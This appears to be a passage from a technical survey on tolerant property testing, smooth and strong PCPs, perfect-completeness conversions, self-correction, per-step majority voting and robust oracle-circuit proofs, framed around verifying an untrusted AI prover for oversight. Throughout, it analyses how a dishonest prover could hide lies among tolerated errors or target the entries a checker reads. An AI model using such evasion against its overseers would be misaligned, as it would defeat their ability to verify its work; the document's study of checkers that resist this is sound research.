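If the minimum distance is too small, hidden lies can make the message ambiguous. Suppose two codewords differ in 60,000 positions and ε2 is still 4%. A lying prover can copy one codeword in half of those positions and the other in the rest. The resulting string differs from each codeword in 30,000 entries, so the tester may accept it, and the prover can later claim to have meant either message. The table 0, 1, 1, 1 has the same problem on a small scale. It is one entry away from three different linear functions, so a decoder can't determine which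 one the prover encoded.

The Hadamard code has a minimum distance of 1/2, so any table at distance less than 1/4 decodes to a single message. Bellare and colleagues proved that every table at distance 1/4 or more fails at least 45/128 of the linearity tests, or about 35%. A checker could therefore tolerate a failure rate of one third and be sure of a unique message. An honest prover with 10% of its entries wrong would stay below that threshold because it fails at most 30% of the tests. A liar could get up to a sixth of the entries wrong without changing the message.

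This protection works only if the checker decodes. If the checker reads 20 random entries directly from a table with 1.37% wrong entries, it has about a 24% chance of reading a wrong one. With 4% wrong entries, the chance is 56%. If the liar can predict which entry the checker will read, it can put a lie there. The checker can avoid this by working out each entry it needs from other, randomly chosen entries. Some of the repair methods also use this technique, which is called self-correction.

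### False messages that pass every test

Unique decoding guarantees one message, but that message can still be false. A Hadamard table with 2^20 entries encodes a 20-bit message. There are 2^20 such messages, and the correct table for each passes every linearity test.

Suppose the 20 bits are the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. A liar changes one answer and encodes the result without any errors. The liar's table differs from the table for the true answers in 524,288 entries, which is half of them, but its distance to the nearest codeword is 0, so it passes every linearity test. An honest prover with all 20 answers right and 1% of its entries wrong fails about 3% of the tests, so it does worse than the liar. A prover who honestly believed the wrong answer and encoded it correctly would also pass every test.

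The bound of ε2·n lies doesn't apply to this false message, because it limits the number of wrong entries relative to the nearest valid input, and here the table is valid. To fix this, we can define "valid" more narrowly. If the message is supposed to satisfy a formula, the checker can accept only encodings of satisfying assignments, as PCP verifiers do, so that the table for any other message is far from valid. But this works only if the checker can tell from the message and the claim whether the message is acceptable. If the 20 answers are about something outside the proof, such as whether an expert would approve a contract clause, a false set of answers can be consistent, and the checker has to ask the expert.

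Even with a better definition of "valid", the checker can't tell lies from mistakes, no matter how many entries it reads. A wrong entry in a table of bits can have only one value, so a liar that puts its lies where an honest prover would have made mistakes produces an identical table. But unlike an honest prover, a liar can choose to falsify the entries that matter most.

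## Codes and proofs that tolerate small errors

If a checker reads some entries of a proof far more often than others, a few honest mistakes in those entries can make the checker reject an almost perfect proof. Designers can avoid this by spreading the checker's reads evenly over the proof. They can also have the checker measure how wrong each part is instead of requiring it to be perfect.

### Codes whose testers accept correctable strings

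Guruswami and Rudra wanted testers that accept the strings a decoder can correct, so they expressed both thresholds of a tolerant tester as fractions of the code's minimum distance. Ideally, a tester would accept every string within half the minimum distance of a codeword, the limit of unique decoding, and reject every string slightly farther away. They couldn't achieve this, so they aimed for thresholds at smaller constant fractions that are not too far apart.

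Some standard testers have almost no tolerance. A codeword of the Reed–Solomon code lists the values of a polynomial of degree at most k at n points. Any k + 1 values determine the polynomial, so the usual tester reads k + 2 random values and checks whether the last one fits the polynomial through the others. If one value is wrong, the tester rejects whenever it reads that value, which happens with probability (k + 2)/n. With n = 1,000 and k = 498, one error makes the tester reject half the time, although a decoder could correct up to 250 errors.

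This tester makes too many queries to have the built-in tolerance that comes with a few evenly spread ones. To get closer to a few evenly spread queries, Guruswami and Rudra modified a code by Ben-Sasson, Goldreich, Harsha, Sudan and Vadhan. The code uses a PCP of proximity, a proof system whose verifier reads only a few positions of a string and of an attached proof. The verifier always accepts a valid string with the right proof. If the string is more than a fixed distance from valid, it rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever the proof. A few reads can't reliably reveal a small flaw in the string, but Hirahara and Ohsaka (2024), in *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems*, explain that the check becomes reliable if the string is an encoding in an error-correcting code.

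A codeword in the original construction consists of many copies of an ordinary encoding of the message, followed by a proof that the encoding is valid. The copies keep codewords far apart even though the proofs for two different messages might be nearly identical. For a message of k bits, the proof takes up a fraction 1/log k of the codeword, which is about 5% for a million bits and less for longer messages. But the tester queries the proof in every run, so it may always reject a string with perfect copies and a ruined proof, even though that string is close to a codeword.

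Guruswami and Rudra repeated the proof as well, so that it takes up a constant fraction of the codeword, and added extra copies of the proof symbols that are read most often. For any δ between 0 and 1, their tester makes on the order of 1/δ queries, with ε2 of order δ and ε1 of order δ². Ignoring constants, a tester that rejects words at a distance of 10% from the code accepts words at distances up to about 1%. The codewords are longer than the message by a factor that grows with k, but more slowly than any power of k.

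### Why copying symbols is not a general method

The same trick could be tried on any code by repeating each symbol in proportion to how often the tester reads it and having the tester read a random copy. Guruswami and Rudra gave an example in which this stops the tester from working. Their example starts with a code that has a good tester which reads all positions about equally often, and extends each codeword by repeating its last symbol. A tester for the new code can check that the last two symbols agree in half its runs and run the old test in the other half. This tester isn't tolerant, because one wrong symbol at the end makes it reject half the time.

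The recipe would fill about half of the new codeword with copies of those two symbols. If a prover flips all of these copies, the resulting string is far from every codeword, but it passes nearly every test because the copies agree with one another and the old test rarely reads the last symbol.

Guruswami and Rudra concluded that there didn't seem to be a general way to convert a code's standard tester into a tolerant one. The later constructions below still get their tolerance from their particular designs. For properties in general, no conversion can always keep the number of queries constant, because Fischer and Fortnow found properties that can be tested with a constant number of queries but need more for tolerant testing.

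Guruswami and Rudra also left open whether codes with short codewords and a large minimum distance could have a tolerant tester that makes a constant number of queries. The codes of Dinur and colleagues have such a tester. Each position in a codeword corresponds to a square in a network. The tester picks a random vertex of the network, reads the positions for all the squares around it and checks whether they form a codeword of a small fixed code. Since every square has four vertices as its corners, the tester is equally likely to read any position.

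If the tester reads q positions per run, a string at distance δ from the code fails at most a fraction qδ of the tests. Dinur and colleagues proved that it also fails at least a fraction κδ, for a constant κ > 0. A checker that counts failures can therefore accept strings within distance ε1 of the code and reject strings beyond distance ε2 whenever ε2 > (q/κ)ε1.

Tolerant testing doesn't guarantee that a checker can recover individual entries. *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids* (Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan, 2018) studies tables that list a low-degree polynomial's values on all n-bit strings. It proves that these tables have tolerant testers over every field (the number system for the coefficients), and that the number of queries depends only on the degree. But when the coefficients are real numbers, a checker can't recover a chosen entry from a slightly damaged table unless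 the number of queries grows with n.

This is true even for polynomials of degree 1. Almost all inputs have roughly as many 0s as 1s, so erasing the entries for all other inputs removes only a small fraction of the table. Bafna and colleagues showed that a small number of the remaining entries is not enough to determine the value at the all-ones input. A checker can therefore confirm that such a table is nearly valid and still be unable to correct the entry it needs.

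### PCPs that the verifier reads evenly

*Smooth and Strong PCPs* (Paradise, 2019) shows how PCP verifiers come to read some proof entries more often than others. The usual construction combines two verifiers and yields a proof with a short piece and a much longer one. The combined verifier reads some entries from each piece in every test, so it reads each entry of the short piece far more often than each entry of the long one.

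Suppose a proof has a million entries, 1,000 in the short piece and 999,000 in the long one, and each test reads one entry from the short piece and two from the long one. An honest prover gets 1,000 entries wrong. If these errors fall at random, only about 0.3% of the tests read a wrong entry. If they fill the short piece, every test reads a wrong entry, and the verifier may reject every time. The distance from a correct proof is 0.001 in both cases. A prover could easily make the second kind of error, since one mistake early in computing the short piece could make all of it wrong.

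A smooth verifier avoids this by reading every position with equal probability. If it makes q queries, it therefore accepts any proof that is δ-close to a correct one with probability at least 1 − qδ (Bhangale, Harsha and colleagues, 2020, *Rigid Matrices From Rectangular PCPs*).

As with the built-in tolerance of ordinary testers, at most a fraction qδ of the tests read a wrong entry. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, so it accepts one with errors with probability at least 1 − qδ, compared with 2/3 − qδ for ordinary testers. With q = 3 and δ = 0.001, it accepts at least 99.7% of the time, wherever the errors are.

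To construct matrices with special properties, Bhangale and colleagues replaced a correct proof with a nearby one that was simpler to describe. They relied on the verifier to accept the nearby proof often too.

Paradise makes the two-piece verifier smooth by copying both pieces in the right proportions. In the example, this takes 1,998 copies of the short piece and three of the long one. In each test, the verifier picks a random copy of each piece and reads the same three entries as before. It then checks one entry from each piece against another copy, which brings the total to five reads. The proof now has 4,995,000 entries, all equally likely to be read. If 0.1% of them are wrong, at most 0.5% of the tests read a wrong entry, wherever the errors are.

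This copying works where the recipe for codes failed because Paradise places a stronger requirement on the original verifier, which must reject with probability at least proportional to the distance in the worst-affected piece. The code with the repeated last symbol doesn't meet this requirement, since a prover could get the whole two-symbol piece wrong and almost never fail a test.

### Estimating a proof's errors from its failures

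Smoothness limits how often a nearly correct proof fails. Rejecting proofs that are far from correct also requires a lower limit on how often those fail. A PCP is strong if, for some constant α > 0, the verifier rejects every alleged proof with probability at least α times its distance from the nearest correct proof. Like Goldreich's stronger definition, this condition also covers incorrect proofs of true claims.

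Paradise proved that every claim in NP has a PCP that is both smooth and strong, with proofs of polynomial length and a constant number of queries. There is also an efficient procedure that turns each certificate for the claim into its own correct proof, so an honest prover who has a certificate can write the proof down. For a proof at distance δ from correct, the failure rate r satisfies

αδ ≤ r ≤ qδ.

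A checker can therefore estimate r and accept if the estimate is low enough. Suppose q = 10, α = 0.5, and the honest error rate is at most 0.1%. Then the honest proof fails at most 1% of the tests, while a proof at distance 4% or more fails at least 2%. If the checker runs 4,300 tests and accepts when at most 64 fail, it accepts the honest proof more than 99% of the time and a proof at distance 4% only about 1% of the time. This makes it a tolerant verifier with ε1 = 0.1% and ε2 = 4%. It makes 43,000 reads, regardless of the proof's length.

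With more tests, the checker could bring ε2 down towards qε1/α, which is 2% here. The theorem promises only that q and α are constants, so these values are illustrative, and they matter a great deal:

| Queries per test, q | α | Smallest ratio ε2/ε1 this argument allows | Largest honest error rate at which true and false claims stay separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.5% |
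| 100 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.05% |

Constructions tend to lose ground on both numbers. Paradise's method of merging pieces adds queries and also divides α by 3.

The last column covers false claims, where the limit of ε2·n hidden lies does not apply because there is no correct proof to compare with. Paradise's definition sets the distance to 1 in this case, so the verifier rejects every alleged proof with probability at least α. A nearly correct proof of a true claim fails at most a fraction qε1 of the tests, and a checker can distinguish the two cases if qε1 is less than α.

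Checking only whether the claim is true takes far fewer tests. With q = 10, α = 0.5 and an honest error rate of 1%, the honest proof fails at most 10% of the tests and any proof of a false claim fails at least half. The checker can run 20 tests, using 200 reads in total, and accept if at most five fail. It wrongly rejects the honest proof about 1% of the time and accepts a false claim about 2% of the time. Acceptance is good evidence for the claim but weak evidence about the individual entries, since a proof that fails a quarter of the tests could be at distance 50% from a correct one.

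If the entries don't matter, the PCP doesn't have to be strong. Smoothness and ordinary soundness are enough to separate nearly correct proofs of true claims from all proofs of false ones. Bhangale and colleagues constructed short, smooth PCPs for computations of 2^n steps, with proofs longer than the computation by only a factor polynomial in n. Paradise notes that any PCP can be made smooth by lengthening the proof by a constant factor, and names short PCPs that are both smooth and strong as a goal for further work.

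### Measuring how wrong each part is

If a verifier reads a thousand entries per test and an honest proof has 0.1% errors, a typical test includes one wrong entry and the bound 1 − qδ is zero. However, such a verifier reads enough entries to distinguish a part that is slightly wrong from one that is badly wrong, so it can use that difference instead.

For example, a codeword of a tensor code is a table in which every row and every column is a codeword of some smaller code. The natural tester reads a random row or column in full. If a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and 0.1% of its entries are wrong at random, only 37% of the rows have no errors, so a strict tester rejects 63% of the time. A tester that accepts any row or column within 1% of a codeword almost never rejects, because it allows ten wrong entries and there is usually about one. Even if the errors are not random, the average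 fraction of wrong entries per row or column is still 0.1%, so at most a tenth of the rows and a tenth of the columns can exceed 1%.

A table that is far from the tensor code can also have rows and columns that are only slightly wrong. Guruswami and Rudra report a construction by Paul Valiant in which every column is a codeword and every row has at most one wrong entry, but the table is at distance 1/20 from the tensor code. A tester that tolerates one error per row always accepts this table.

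A tester is robust with factor K if a string's distance from the code is at most K times the average distance between the part the tester reads and the nearest content it would accept. In Valiant's example, the average distance of the parts shrinks towards zero as the rows get longer, while the whole table stays at distance 5% from the code, so no constant K works.

In *Robust Locally Testable Codes and Products of Codes* (2017, first presented in 2004), Ben-Sasson and Sudan proved that tensor codes with three or more dimensions do have robust testers. For a three-dimensional code, the tester reads a random two-dimensional slice. The theorem requires that codewords of the smaller code differ in nearly all positions (more than 95% in three dimensions), so the entries can't be single bits. The proven factor is K = 2^16 = 65,536. Robust tests can be nested, so that the tester reads only a random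 slice of the slice, but the factors multiply, and two levels give K = 2^32.

These factors leave very little tolerance. If the tester reads all positions equally often, the average distance of the parts is at most ε1 for a string that is ε1-close to the code. For an ε2-far string, the average is more than ε2/K. The guarantee therefore requires ε1 < ε2/K. With K = 65,536, it covers at most 15 wrong entries per million, even if ε2 is close to 1. The actual robustness may be much better than the proven value.

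Polynomials give a far better factor. A Reed–Muller codeword is a table of the values of a polynomial in several variables with a limited degree. The tester picks a random line through the table and measures how far the values on it are from the nearest one-variable polynomial within the same degree limit. Guruswami and Rudra quote a theorem of Friedl and Sudan for fields that are large enough compared with the degree. If the average distance over the lines is at most 1/9, the table's distance from the nearest codeword is at most twice that average. A table with 1% of its entries wrong has an average of at most 1%, while a table at distance more than 4% has an average of more than 2%, so a checker can tell them apart by averaging its measurements over enough lines.

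Guruswami and Rudra used a threshold instead of an average. Their tester reads one part of the string and accepts if that part is within τ of acceptable. It accepts strings within τ/3 of the code with probability at least 2/3. But their guarantee of rejection applies only to strings at distance more than K(τ + 2)/3 from the code. When K is 1.5 or more, this bound is at least 1, and no string is farther than 1 from the code, so the guarantee covers no strings. This includes the line test, for which they take K = 9.

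Running the thresholded test many times and counting the failures gives only a weak guarantee. A table at distance just over 4% might have completely wrong values on 1% of its lines and errors of 1% on all the others. With a threshold of 1%, only 1% of the lines would fail. An honest prover with an error rate of 0.01% could in principle fail just as often if all its errors were on a few lines. Counting therefore works only for honest error rates below about 0.01%, while averaging works up to 2%.

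Thresholds do not help with tests that read only a few bits. The linearity test reads three bits, so the smallest nonzero error in the part it reads is 1/3. A threshold below 1/3 gives the strict test, and a threshold of 1/3 accepts everything, because flipping one bit always makes the equation hold. The checker instead has to count how many runs of such a test fail.

Bhangale and colleagues define robust soundness for PCPs using a distance threshold ρ. If the claim is false, then for any proof, the part the verifier reads is within ρ of something acceptable with probability less than s. A verifier that accepts everything within ρ therefore still accepts a false claim with probability less than s. If the verifier is also smooth, the expected fraction of wrong entries in the part it reads equals the fraction in the whole proof. For an honest proof with error rate ε1, the fraction of wrong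 entries in that part then exceeds ρ with probability at most ε1/ρ. With ε1 = 1% and ρ = 10%, the verifier accepts the honest proof at least 90% of the time, however many entries it reads.

Most PCP constructions instead use robust soundness to reduce the number of reads. The first verifier chooses a part of the proof, and a PCP of proximity checks that part with a few reads, using an additional proof from the prover. This check can detect only parts that are far from acceptable, so the first verifier has to ensure that a false claim produces such parts. The combined verifier no longer reads enough to measure how wrong a part is, so its tolerance has to come from reading the proof evenly. Combining the verifiers disrupts this because it produces pieces of very different lengths.

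## Repairing errors so that the checker can stay strict

A prover or checker can repair errors before the final check instead of tolerating them. An honest prover then passes every test, and the checker can still reject at the first failure.

"Completeness error" can mean two different problems. In one, the verifier sometimes rejects a correct proof by chance, as Håstad's three-bit verifier does. In the other, the prover has written wrong entries. General methods can eliminate chance rejections, but they only partly help with wrong entries.

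### Correct proofs that fail by chance

One solution is to design tests that a correct proof never fails. *Query efficient PCPs with perfect completeness* (Håstad and Khot, 2005) improved a verifier by Samorodnitsky and Trevisan. The earlier verifier reads k² + 2k bits, almost always accepts a correct proof and accepts a false claim with probability about 2^(−k²). Linear equations can't give perfect completeness, so the paper used a test that reads five bits and accepts if b1 = b2 + b3 + (b4 AND b5) modulo 2. The new verifier always accepts a correct proof and reads k² + 4k bits. But the test doesn't help a prover who makes mistakes, because the equation always fails if b1 is the only wrong bit.

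*Hamming Weight Proofs of Proximity with One-Sided Error* (Arnon, Ben-David and Yogev, 2024) gives a practical reason for wanting perfect completeness. If a correct proof can fail, a malicious party can search for a random choice that makes it fail and present the failure as evidence that the prover cheated.

Bafna and Vyas found a conversion that works for any PCP whose completeness c and soundness s differ by a constant. Suppose a verifier uses r = 20 random bits and so has 2^20 (about a million) possible tests. The best proof of a true claim passes at least 90% of them, and no proof of a false claim passes more than 50%. If the prover runs all the tests and reports that 90% passed, the verifier needs to confirm this without repeating them.

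The prover therefore adds the values of a circuit to the proof. The bottom layer has one bit per test, which is 1 if the test passes. Each higher layer has half as many bits as the one below it, up to a single bit at the top. Each bit above the bottom layer is the output of a threshold gate, which takes a fixed number of bits from the layer below and outputs 1 if at least 80% of them are 1s.

The wiring spreads the gates' inputs so evenly that if a small fraction of one layer's bits are 0s, that fraction at least halves in the next layer. In the example, up to about 105,000 of the million bottom bits are 0s, but at most 26,000 of the 524,000 bits in the next layer are. From the ninth layer above the bottom onward, there are no 0s, so the top bit is 1. If the claim is false, the fraction of 1s stays too low, and a correctly computed top bit is 0.

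The verifier picks a random test and one gate in each layer. It checks that each chosen bit agrees with its inputs and that the top bit is 1. An honest prover always passes. A liar can make the top bit 1 only if more than 10% of the bits in some layer disagree with their inputs, so each round of checks catches the liar with probability at least 10%. After 38 rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2%.

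The verifier reads a constant number of bits in each of r layers, so the conversion adds O(r) queries. It also adds O(2^r) bits to the proof, or about two million here. A second version by Bafna and Vyas wires the circuit at random, which roughly squares the fraction of 0s at each layer, from 10% to 1% to 0.01%. About log r layers are then enough, but there is a small chance that the wiring doesn't work.

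Bafna and Vyas also studied Gap-ETH, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying formulas with three variables per clause. It says that no algorithm running in 2^o(n) steps, where n is the number of variables, can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves a constant fraction of clauses unsatisfied. They proved that this conjecture is equivalent to a version with imperfect completeness. Both versions are false, because Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT itself that fast. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker conjecture, which rules out only algorithms with 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps for m clauses, would still make the gap problem hard. The new algorithm is far from practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*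 (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, for formulas with one clause per variable, even an improved version would overtake the best existing methods only at about 2^420 clauses. The conversion to perfect completeness doesn't depend on any of these conjectures.

### Proving that most tests would pass

Arnon and colleagues treat the results of all 2^r tests as one string of bits. The prover has to show that the string's Hamming weight, its fraction of 1s, is high.

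Suppose eight tests are arranged in a circle and one fails. The prover announces the shifts 0, 1 and 2. The verifier picks a random starting point, runs the tests at those three distances from it, and accepts if at least two pass. Any three neighbouring tests include at most one failure, so the verifier always accepts. Now suppose the claim is false and only three of the eight tests pass. Each passing test counts for three starting points, whatever three shifts the prover announces, so there are nine passes in total across the eight starting points. At most four starting points can therefore have two or more passes, so the verifier accepts at most half the time.

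If at least 90% of a million tests pass, some set of 160 shifts gives every starting point at least 120 passes. A standard bound on random sampling shows that 160 random shifts have this property at least about 60% of the time. The prover can check them against the full list of results and draw again if necessary. If at most half of the tests pass, the average over starting points is at most 80 passes, so at most two thirds of the starting points can reach 120. Ten runs reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below 2%.

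The shifts add only 3,200 bits to the proof, but the verifier has to run 160 tests each time. Arnon and colleagues also have versions that save queries by making the proof longer. Their comparison uses q for the original number of queries and ℓ for the original proof length:

| Method | Queries | Proof length |
|---|---|---|
| Bafna and Vyas's circuit | q + O(r) | ℓ + O(2^r) |
| Shifts | O(qr + r²) | ℓ + O(r²) |
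| Shifts with further proofs for groups of starting points | O((q + r) log r) | ℓ + O(2^r/r²) |
| Shifts with a written list of all test results | q + O(r²) | ℓ + 2^r + O(r²) |

If each test reads 10 entries, ten runs of the plain shift method read 16,000 entries and 3,200 bits of shifts. A checker that counts failures can separate the same two cases with 200 reads, but it has a 1% chance of rejecting the honest proof. Perfect completeness therefore takes almost a hundred times as many reads in this example.

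Interaction reduces the number of reads. After the verifier picks a starting point, the prover can state which of the 160 tests pass, and the verifier reruns one of those at random. This takes 190 reads per run, or 1,900 for ten runs, with the same guarantee.

### What these methods do for wrong entries

The circuit and the shifts do not depend on why some tests fail. If a smooth verifier reads 10 entries per test and an honest prover gets 1% of the entries wrong, at least 90% of the tests still pass. The prover can run all the tests on its flawed proof, find shifts that suit the results and attach them, so that the verifier always accepts.

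This combines tolerance with perfect completeness and few queries, which Goldreich's hybrid argument rules out for a tester without a prover. The argument doesn't apply here because the prover chooses the shifts after seeing every test result, and a hybrid string would need different shifts. But the errors remain in the proof, so a dishonest prover can hide lies in it, as with a tolerant checker.

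The added part also has to be correct. In Bafna and Vyas's circuit, every check reads the top bit, so a prover who gets it wrong always fails. If 0.1% of the circuit's bits are wrong at random, 38 checks reject an honest prover nearly half the time. Errors in the shifts do less harm, because each wrong shift makes a starting point lose at most one pass. A prover who leaves a margin of five passes can therefore get five shifts wrong. In either case, the prover could have ordinary software compute the added part, since it follows mechanically from the test results.

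### Self-correction of a linear function

Some codes let a checker recover the right value of a wrong entry. Suppose a table f is at distance δ from a linear function g, and the checker needs g(x). The checker picks a random y and computes f(x + y) − f(y) instead of reading f(x). If f agrees with g at both x + y and y, the result is g(x + y) − g(y), which equals g(x) because g is linear.

For a fixed x, y and x + y are each equally likely to be any position in the table, so each read hits a wrong entry with probability δ. The result is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

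For example, let g add three bits modulo 2, and suppose the table has a single error, f(111) = 0 instead of 1. Then δ = 1/8. Of the eight possible values of y, only 000 and 111 make the checker read the incorrect entry. The other six give the right answer, 1, so the checker recovers g(111) with probability 3/4 even though f(111) is wrong.

The checker can repeat this with new random values of y and take the majority answer. The table shows the largest possible chance of error:

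| Wrong entries in the table | One attempt | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.12% | 0.008% | 0.0005% |
| 5% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |

The vote works only if δ is less than 1/4, because otherwise a single attempt may be wrong half the time.

If a checker directly reads 20 entries from a table with 1.37% errors, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 24%. Recovering each entry by a majority of five attempts lowers that chance to 0.4% and takes 200 reads in total. The 0.4% figure holds even if a liar knows which 20 entries the checker needs, as long as the table is fixed before the checker chooses y. The checker can then apply strict tests to the recovered values.

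The checker still can't be strict from the start. It first needs the linearity test to confirm that the table is close to a linear function, and it has to count failures in that test. The remaining 0.4% also makes completeness imperfect.

A similar method works for low-degree polynomials over a large enough field. To recover the value of a degree-d polynomial at a point, the checker draws a random line through that point, reads the values at d + 1 other points on the line, and computes the missing value from them. If a fraction δ of the entries are wrong, each attempt fails with probability at most (d + 1)δ. For a polynomial of degree 10 with 1% wrong entries, that is at most 11%.

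### Repetition and majority vote

Plain repetition works even when the entries are unrelated. The prover answers each question several times and writes down the most common answer. If a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability 0.1%, independently each time, the majority of three attempts is wrong about three times in a million, so a million-step task would still contain about three errors. With five attempts per step, the error rate falls to about one in 100 million, and the task has a 99% chance of containing no errors.

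The vote has to happen at every step, because almost no complete run would be free of errors, so voting among complete runs would be useless. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that errors also spread in real tasks, where one wrong step by an AI agent makes the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used voting at each step of the disk-moving puzzle with 20 disks, and the system completed more than a million steps without an error. A simple rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, was enough. When only two answers compete, this rule picks the same winner as a majority of five but usually needs only three calls. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, so those rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost.

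Repetition is the best case for repair because it doesn't weaken soundness if the prover votes before submitting its proof. The checker receives one fixed proof and can reject it at the first failed test. A dishonest prover can still repeat the same lie in every vote, but the checker tolerates no additional errors.

### Errors that come back

The calculation for repetition assumes that the errors on each attempt are independent. If a model has a 0.1% chance of getting each step wrong, independently on each attempt, a majority vote of five leaves an expected 0.01 errors in a million steps. But if it gets the same 0.1% of steps wrong every time, 1,000 errors remain after any number of votes. Even if only one error in a thousand recurs every time, a million-step task will contain about one error that voting can't remove.

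Voting can also make errors more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. In the disk-moving experiment, a few steps needed notably more rounds than others, which suggests that the error rate varied between steps.

Self-correction can cope with recurring errors because the checker calculates the answer from random other entries instead of asking the same question again. An entry that is wrong every time does no harm as long as most of the table is right. But this requires an equation that connects the entries, and most questions for a human expert don't have one. For example, the expert's opinions on random contract clauses don't determine whether a particular clause is correct.

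Many classical proof systems get such equations by extending a table of answers to a low-degree polynomial. For instance, if the answer to a two-bit question is the AND of the bits, the polynomial xy gives the same answers for 0s and 1s, and also has the value 6 at x = 2, y = 3. Guan and colleagues note that two central theorems about interactive proofs fail for arbitrary oracles, but hold if the proof system also has access to a low-degree extension of the oracle. A human expert can't provide such an extension, because its values at the additional points generally depend on the answers to all the ordinary questions, including those nobody has asked.

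The prover could collect the expert's answers and encode them itself, but self-correction would then recover the expert's wrong answers along with the right ones.

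## Single-prover proofs for computations that survive wrong answers

The third response restricts the checker to computations whose result doesn't change when a few of an expert's answers are wrong, and it leaves those answers uncorrected. Chen and colleagues developed it for AI oversight in July 2026, and Guan and colleagues found a more efficient version in October.

Both papers use a single untrusted prover. The best-known alternative is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers before a judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic.

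### Robust computations

The papers describe a task as an oracle circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that also contains oracle gates. Each oracle gate sends a question to the oracle and outputs its yes-or-no answer. To check a contract, the oracle gates could send an expert questions about individual clauses, and the other gates could combine the answers into a verdict. The verifier has a description of the circuit but lacks the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks for which nobody can write such a description.

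A computation is ε-robust if changing up to an ε-fraction of its oracle answers never changes its output. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a wrong answer can change the questions that follow. The definition counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the circuit actually asked. If a wrong answer leads to ten unnecessary questions, all answered correctly, that counts as one error.

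Suppose a circuit takes the majority of 1,000 answers and 700 of them are yes. Its output stays the same if any 199 answers change, so it is robust with ε = 19.9%. If only 510 answers are yes, it tolerates nine changes, and ε falls to 0.9%. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input that the verifier is checking, while Chen and colleagues require it for every input. A parity is never usefully robust, because changing any one answer reverses it.

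Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgment. Experts make mistakes, so an output that a few wrong answers could reverse wouldn't mean much even if an expert had answered every question. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They haven't yet established which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Research on debate uses a related measure, fractional block sensitivity.

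### Why no proof system works for every oracle

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that checking a proof of an oracle computation can take about as many oracle queries as running the computation. For any number of steps t, there is a t-step computation that a verifier can't check without making on the order of t queries. This holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover and cheating provers are assumed to have limited computing power.

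The parity of a million random oracle answers shows why. Suppose the parity is odd, and a verifier that makes 1,000 queries accepts the honest prover's proof of this with probability at least 2/3. Now change one randomly chosen answer, which makes the parity even and the claim false. A dishonest prover who knows which answer changed can send exactly what the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier can detect the change only if it queries that answer, which happens with probability at most 0.1%. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 66.5%.

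Barbara and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't apply to oracles that are low-degree polynomials, because two different low-degree polynomials differ in many places. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for these oracles in which the verifier queries the oracle once. Human judgment doesn't have this structure, so for human oracles they rely on robustness. The argument also fails for robust computations, since changing one answer can't make a true claim false.

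### Spot checks

The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. If the list leads to a false output, more than an ε-fraction of the listed answers must be wrong, because a robust computation gives the correct output when at most that fraction is wrong. The verifier can pick random entries and ask the oracle the same questions.

If ε = 1% and the claim is false, each check finds a wrong answer with probability greater than 1%. The chance that 300 checks all miss is at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the verifier catches the false claim at least 95% of the time. With 459 checks, it does so at least 99% of the time. These numbers don't depend on the length of the list.

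The verifier also has to confirm that the claimed output follows from the list, which is too long for it to read in full. The list has to be fixed before the verifier chooses its checks. Otherwise, a prover could choose each entry only when asked for it, give the oracle's true answer every time, and pass even though the true answers don't lead to its claimed output.

### Interactive proofs of proximity

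Chen and colleagues' first solution uses an interactive proof of proximity, which works like a PCP of proximity except that the prover answers the verifier's messages instead of attaching a written proof. The verifier checks the true list of questions and answers. A list is valid if the circuit outputs 1 when it uses the answers in that list. If the true output is 0, robustness makes the true list ε-far from every valid list, so the verifier rejects with high probability.

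The verifier doesn't have the true list, so it has to get entries from the prover. For circuits whose questions depend only on the input, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover and verifier run the proof of proximity up to the point where the verifier knows which positions it wants to read. The known constructions allow all reading to wait until the end.
2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle to check the answer.
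3. The prover uses an interactive proof for ordinary circuits to show that the circuit really asks those questions at those positions.

After steps 2 and 3, the verifier has entries of the true list, except with small probability, so the guarantee of the proof of proximity applies.

Step 3 fails if later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the circuit's first question is whether a contract caps liability. If the answer is yes, the second question is whether the cap is lawful; if no, it is whether the contract needs one. To show that a second-round question is the right one, the prover has to prove something about the first-round answers, which come from the oracle.

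A second proof of proximity, about the first-round list, doesn't solve this, because it guarantees only that the second-round questions follow from some list close to the true first-round list. Many lists are that close, and they can lead to different second-round questions. The prover could choose among them after learning which positions the verifier wants to read, so the second-round list isn't fixed and the first proof loses its guarantee.

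Chen and colleagues fix this with checksums, which are shorter strings computed from the lists. The prover sends a checksum of each round's list at the start, and every later proof must also show that the lists match their checksums. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, so two different lists close to the same list always have different checksums. The prover can no longer choose among nearby lists, because at most one of them matches the checksum.

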